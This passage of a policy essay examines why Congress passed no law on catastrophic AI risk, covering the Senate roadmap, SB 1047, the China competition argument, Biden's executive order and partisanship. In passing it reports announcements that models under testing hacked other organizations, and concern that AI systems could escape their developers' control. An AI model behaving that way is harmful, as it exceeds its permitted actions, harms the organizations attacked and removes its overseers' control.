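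The alternative that she and Eshoo proposed also had gaps, because controls on laboratory supplies don't address cyberattacks or a system that escapes its developer's control. Congress didn't adopt those controls. Lofgren's committee approved a bill on screening synthetic DNA that September, but neither it nor the committee's other AI bills became law.

Before the roadmap, members had expressed this doubt more mildly. The Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence* reported that after the forum on doomsday scenarios in December 2023, Young said there were "many gradations" between doomsday and no doomsday. He also said he wanted a vocabulary and a method for measuring them. The roadmap's long list of things to study fits that view.

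Lieu had signed the statement on extinction risk, but he was also hesitant to regulate. In June 2024 he said that he and his colleagues were "still gathering data" on whether AI could help someone build a chemical or biological weapon, and that prevention could get very complicated (Roll Call's *Downplaying AI’s existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024)). He was more willing to act where the rule was simple. He and Jacobs had backed a provision in the House committee's version of the defense bill that required a human in the loop for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

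Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, saw the same uncertainty as a reason not to wait. As Roll Call reported, he argued that if lawmakers waited for concrete harms, regulation would almost certainly come too late, because policymakers are slower than AI developers, nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and models spread quickly once they exist.

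Members of Congress now have more evidence of catastrophic risk. On August 10, 2026, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) sent Speaker Johnson a letter asking him to hold open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies, citing announcements by OpenAI and Anthropic that models they were testing had hacked other organizations. By September, LaCasse reported, lawmakers in both parties were floating proposals amid concern that developers might lose control of their models. Their interest grew with the evidence, which suggests that some members' doubts had been sincere.

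### Harms that people could already see

Lofgren had put visible harms first from the start. At a House Science hearing in June 2023, she listed misinformation and discrimination first among AI's risks and ended by noting that "some have even posited existential risks," according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. That October, she asked Congress to consider rules against "demonstrable harms" (Axios' *Biden signs AI executive order, sparking agency work* (2023)).

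Many of her colleagues wrote bills with similar aims. The 2023 examples in *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) would have limited generative AI in political campaigns, restricted employers' use of AI to watch their workers, and protected people's voices and faces from copying. Heinrich, one of the four senators who wrote the roadmap, opened a hearing three weeks after it was published by warning that AI could transform the labor market "in the very near future" (Joint Economic Committee's *Opening Remarks for Hearing* (2024)).

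At least one senator thought catastrophic risks deserved more attention. Opening a Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee hearing during the same Congress, the senator said that members had paid considerable attention to many of AI's public safety risks but less to catastrophic ones, such as terrorists using AI to develop unconventional weapons.

Lawmakers have good reasons to start with visible harms. If a criminal clones a woman's voice and uses it to rob her parents, lawmakers can ask the family what happened, write a narrow rule, and later check whether such fraud has fallen. They can't do any of that for a man-made pandemic that hasn't happened. Congress also has little time, and members who put a hypothetical harm first would have to explain that choice to people who have already been harmed.

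Eight California Democrats in Congress objected that SB 1047 was "skewed toward addressing extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored problems such as deepfakes. Scott Wiener, the bill's author, rejected the word "existential," which made the risks sound more remote than the ones his bill addressed. These included attacks on the power grid or the banking system and the use of AI to help create new pathogens, which could be catastrophic without threatening human survival.

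He also listed nine other California bills on subjects including election deepfakes and automated decisions. He explained that the state legislature considered such bills one at a time, so no single bill had to cover everything. The legislature passed bills on both kinds of harm in one session. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed 17 AI bills that year, a lawyer at DLA Piper told Roll Call.

Congress members' preference for addressing visible harms better explains which AI bills they wrote than why they passed no law on catastrophic risk. If other AI problems had taken up all the available time, Congress should have passed several laws on them, but it had passed almost none by January 2025.

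### China and Europe

Members worried about foreign competition from the beginning. At Altman's hearing in May 2023, Coons was concerned that China wanted its AI to reinforce the Communist Party's values, and asked how the United States could promote AI that strengthened open societies (quoted in Leach). In September, after the first Insight Forum, Schumer said that the European Union "went too fast" with its AI law, while Rounds and other Republicans warned that Congress was not ready to legislate (Axios' *CEOs tell senators*).

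Rounds gave the clearest version of this argument on December 6, when the EU was about to agree on its AI Act. He told reporters that he wasn't worried about falling behind Europe on regulation. If the Europeans regulated, "they will chase AI development to the United States," according to Axios. He did not want American rules to then drive it to the country's adversaries. That morning Schumer had announced the day's two forums, one on doomsday scenarios and the other partly on the risks of falling behind the Chinese government (Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On Today’s Bipartisan AI Insight Forums*).

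A person who takes catastrophic risk seriously can accept the argument that a safety law would make everyone less safe if it caused the United States to lose its lead over China. On this view, if careful American companies slow down and less careful Chinese ones don't, the first dangerous system may come from the developer least likely to control it.

Rounds's remark about where companies would locate is the weaker part of the case. Wiener pointed out that SB 1047 applied to companies that did business in California, wherever they built their models. Romney's federal bill likewise covered any sufficiently large model that Americans could use. A developer that moved would still be covered by either bill unless it also gave up its customers there. Lofgren's own example was Meta's decision not to release some advanced models in Europe, which was a loss for Europeans but did not involve moving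 Meta's research.

Moving to China would also be an unlikely way to escape government control. Rijul Gupta, who ran the deepfake detection company DeepMedia, told Blumenthal's subcommittee that China had a "state-driven approach" to AI and urged senators not to copy its regulations, according to Leach.

The concern that regulation would slow American developers is harder to dismiss. If the American lead were one year, a 90-day review that stopped all work would use up a quarter of it. The actual loss would be smaller, because a company can train its next model while the government reviews the last one. A licensing law could even protect the lead. Both versions of Romney's proposal would have required developers to guard their models against theft, and a rival could close the gap by stealing a finished model.

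Of the reasons for lawmakers' reluctance, foreign competition best fits the contents of the roadmap. The roadmap's firmest language concerned threats from abroad, including foreign work on AGI. Lofgren and Eshoo made a familiar argument in August 2024 when they warned that the US lead over China was "by no means guaranteed."

### The White House was already acting

Members could point to steps the Biden administration had already taken, including the voluntary commitments it announced in July 2023 from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House fact sheet *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* called them a critical step toward responsible AI. The companies promised internal and external security testing before release. The promises about particular AI systems covered only generative models "overall more powerful than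 the current industry frontier" (CNAS 2023), so GPT-4 was exempt.

WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) pointed out that the companies' testing commitment set no common series of tests or benchmarks. A company could test for six months with outside biologists or for a week with its own staff, and in either case say it had kept the commitment.

Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023, added a legal duty for companies to share the results of their safety tests with the government (The Washington Times, 2023). The duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold that Romney's group later borrowed, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Developers also had to report their training plans and how they protected the finished model from theft. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean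 War-era law that gives presidents some power over industry for national defense.

The order did not require approval, so a company could still release a model that had produced alarming results. But officials would at least have known about those results, which no other federal rule ensured.

Leading Democrats wanted Congress to act even with the order in place. Four days before Biden signed it, Schumer said that the Senate was months away from taking up legislation that would build on it (The Washington Times (2023)). When it came out, he called it a massive step but said that all executive orders were limited and that Congress now had to "augment, expand, and cement" it (Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Statement on President Biden’s Artificial Intelligence Executive Order*). Beyer also said that Congress needed to act because the executive branch could do only so much alone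 (MeriTalk's *Eyes Turn to Congress for Action to Reinforce AI Order*).

By the following summer, members were citing federal activity as a reason for California to hold back. Lofgren and Eshoo wrote that federal agencies and Congress were considering additional rules. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, Lofgren said that "Congress and the Administration are both moving on AI governance" (House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024)). There was a sensible case for letting agencies go first, because they had more experts than Congress, and lawmakers would have learned from a year or two of company reports what was worth putting into a statute.

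Wiener didn't believe Congress was moving. He replied that, apart from banning TikTok, it had passed no major technology legislation "since computers used floppy disks to share data." In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), Newsom justified his decision partly by citing the US AI Safety Institute, which was developing guidance on national security risks. But he also wrote that a California-only approach might be warranted, especially if Congress did not act.

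The bills to establish that institute in law, including Lofgren's, then expired in Congress. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly because of federal work that Congress never wrote into law. Days after the veto, Americans for Responsible Innovation asked California members of Congress who had opposed the bill to lead on the parts they had supported, including whistleblower protections (MacKenzie, in *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*).

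President Trump revoked Biden's order within hours of his inauguration in January 2025, according to the Federal Bar Association's *Developing or Using Artificial Intelligence*. This ended the reporting duty and left only the voluntary commitments, which had never been enforceable. Members should have expected this. A month before Lofgren first wrote to Wiener, the Republican platform had promised to cancel the order. Congress could have made the reporting rule a statute, which Trump could not have repealed without Congress.

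### Party

Party affiliation explains little about lawmakers' positions on AI regulation in 2023. Schumer said that October, with some justification, that Democrats and Republicans were not butting heads over AI. The Republicans Hawley, Romney and Moran helped write the two strictest proposals of that Congress. The most thorough argument against California's SB 1047 came from Democrats, including former Speaker Nancy Pelosi, who called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed" (Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024)).

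Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, recalls Pelosi telling him in 2023 that AI was the most important issue Congress would face. She still opposed SB 1047. Politico suggested that this was because Wiener might run against her daughter for Pelosi's seat, but she told KQED that her position had "nothing to do with elections." There is no good way to check, which is a general problem with relying on politicians' own explanations of their votes.

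Republican leaders were cautious about regulating AI early on. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Frank Lucas*, Lucas (2023) warned that "rushing to regulate" AI could damage innovation and American leadership, and called for a measured approach. Speaker Johnson also stressed American leadership when he explained why the House had set up its task force. Neither man ruled out new laws. Republicans took a sharper position in July 2024, when the party adopted its platform and Cruz dismissed the existential dangers of AI as "all theoretical." This was two months after Schumer's group released its roadmap, so it can help explain why bills failed at the end of 2024 but not why the group had asked for so little.

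The parties have since moved further apart. In 2026, NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* used public statements and bills to classify 256 members as generally positive about AI, generally critical, or mixed. Nearly 70 percent of the Republicans were positive and nearly 60 percent of the Democrats were critical. Fewer than 15 percent of each party held the view more common in the other.

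The journalist emailed every member to check the results and moved about a dozen Democrats out of the critical group, mostly after anxious messages from their staff. The categories are subjective and cover issues from data centers to chatbots for children. A member who likes AI in general may still want AI models tested for biological weapons risks, so members could be less divided on catastrophic risk than on AI overall.

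This division did not hold in earlier years. A study by Heonuk Ha of the University of Michigan found that Democrats were the more active and more positive party in promoting AI through bills in Congress, according to Niskanen Center's *Making AI Policy*.

Evidence from state legislatures may help explain why cooperation on AI became harder in Congress. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They found broad support across parties before the parties had settled positions on AI. Cooperation became harder as legislators linked AI to existing partisan disputes and moved from mild measures to stronger ones.

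Only about 2 percent of the legislators contacted replied, and none served in Congress, but the pattern matches what happened there. Senators of both parties could agree to hold hearings and study risks. They found it much harder to agree on whether a bill should let a federal agency stop a company from releasing a product.

### How often members spoke about catastrophe

No published study seems to have counted how often members of Congress mentioned catastrophic risk in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted passages from the Judiciary subcommittee's hearings by theme but did not report how common each theme was, so that study can't show whether senators spent more time on AI's benefits than on biological weapons.

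*What Washington Says About AGI*, a January 2026 post, comes closest to a count of lawmakers' views. It used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search for every current member's public statements on AI, and GPT-4o to score each member on how seriously they took AGI, how worried they were about existential risk, and how much they focused on competition with China. The search found no substantial quotations about AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress.

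Roughly 20 members of Congress took AGI seriously, by one estimate that listed 21 names. Seven of the 21, including six Republicans, were mostly worried about losing a race with China. The other 14, including Blumenthal, Hawley, Rounds, Lieu and Beyer, had shown at least some possible concern about safety. Statements on existential risk showed no clear party pattern, although most of the members who seemed most worried were Democrats.

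These numbers are rough. The post's author checked the quotations and some of the scores, but called the scores noisy. Some judgments rest on very little evidence. For Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican, it was a 2023 podcast he recorded with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known advocate of the view that AI is likely to kill everyone. Other members may have been worried without saying so in public. The post also describes the Congress that took office in 2025, without Romney, so it doesn't show how many members were worried when the roadmap came out. The number was probably about the same or lower, in which case supporters of a licensing law had to persuade a Congress in which very few members had ever raised the subject.

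Competition with China eventually led some members to discuss catastrophic risk. At a June 2025 House hearing on keeping America ahead in AI, Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their advanced systems, and whether the United States might too. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members" (Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*).
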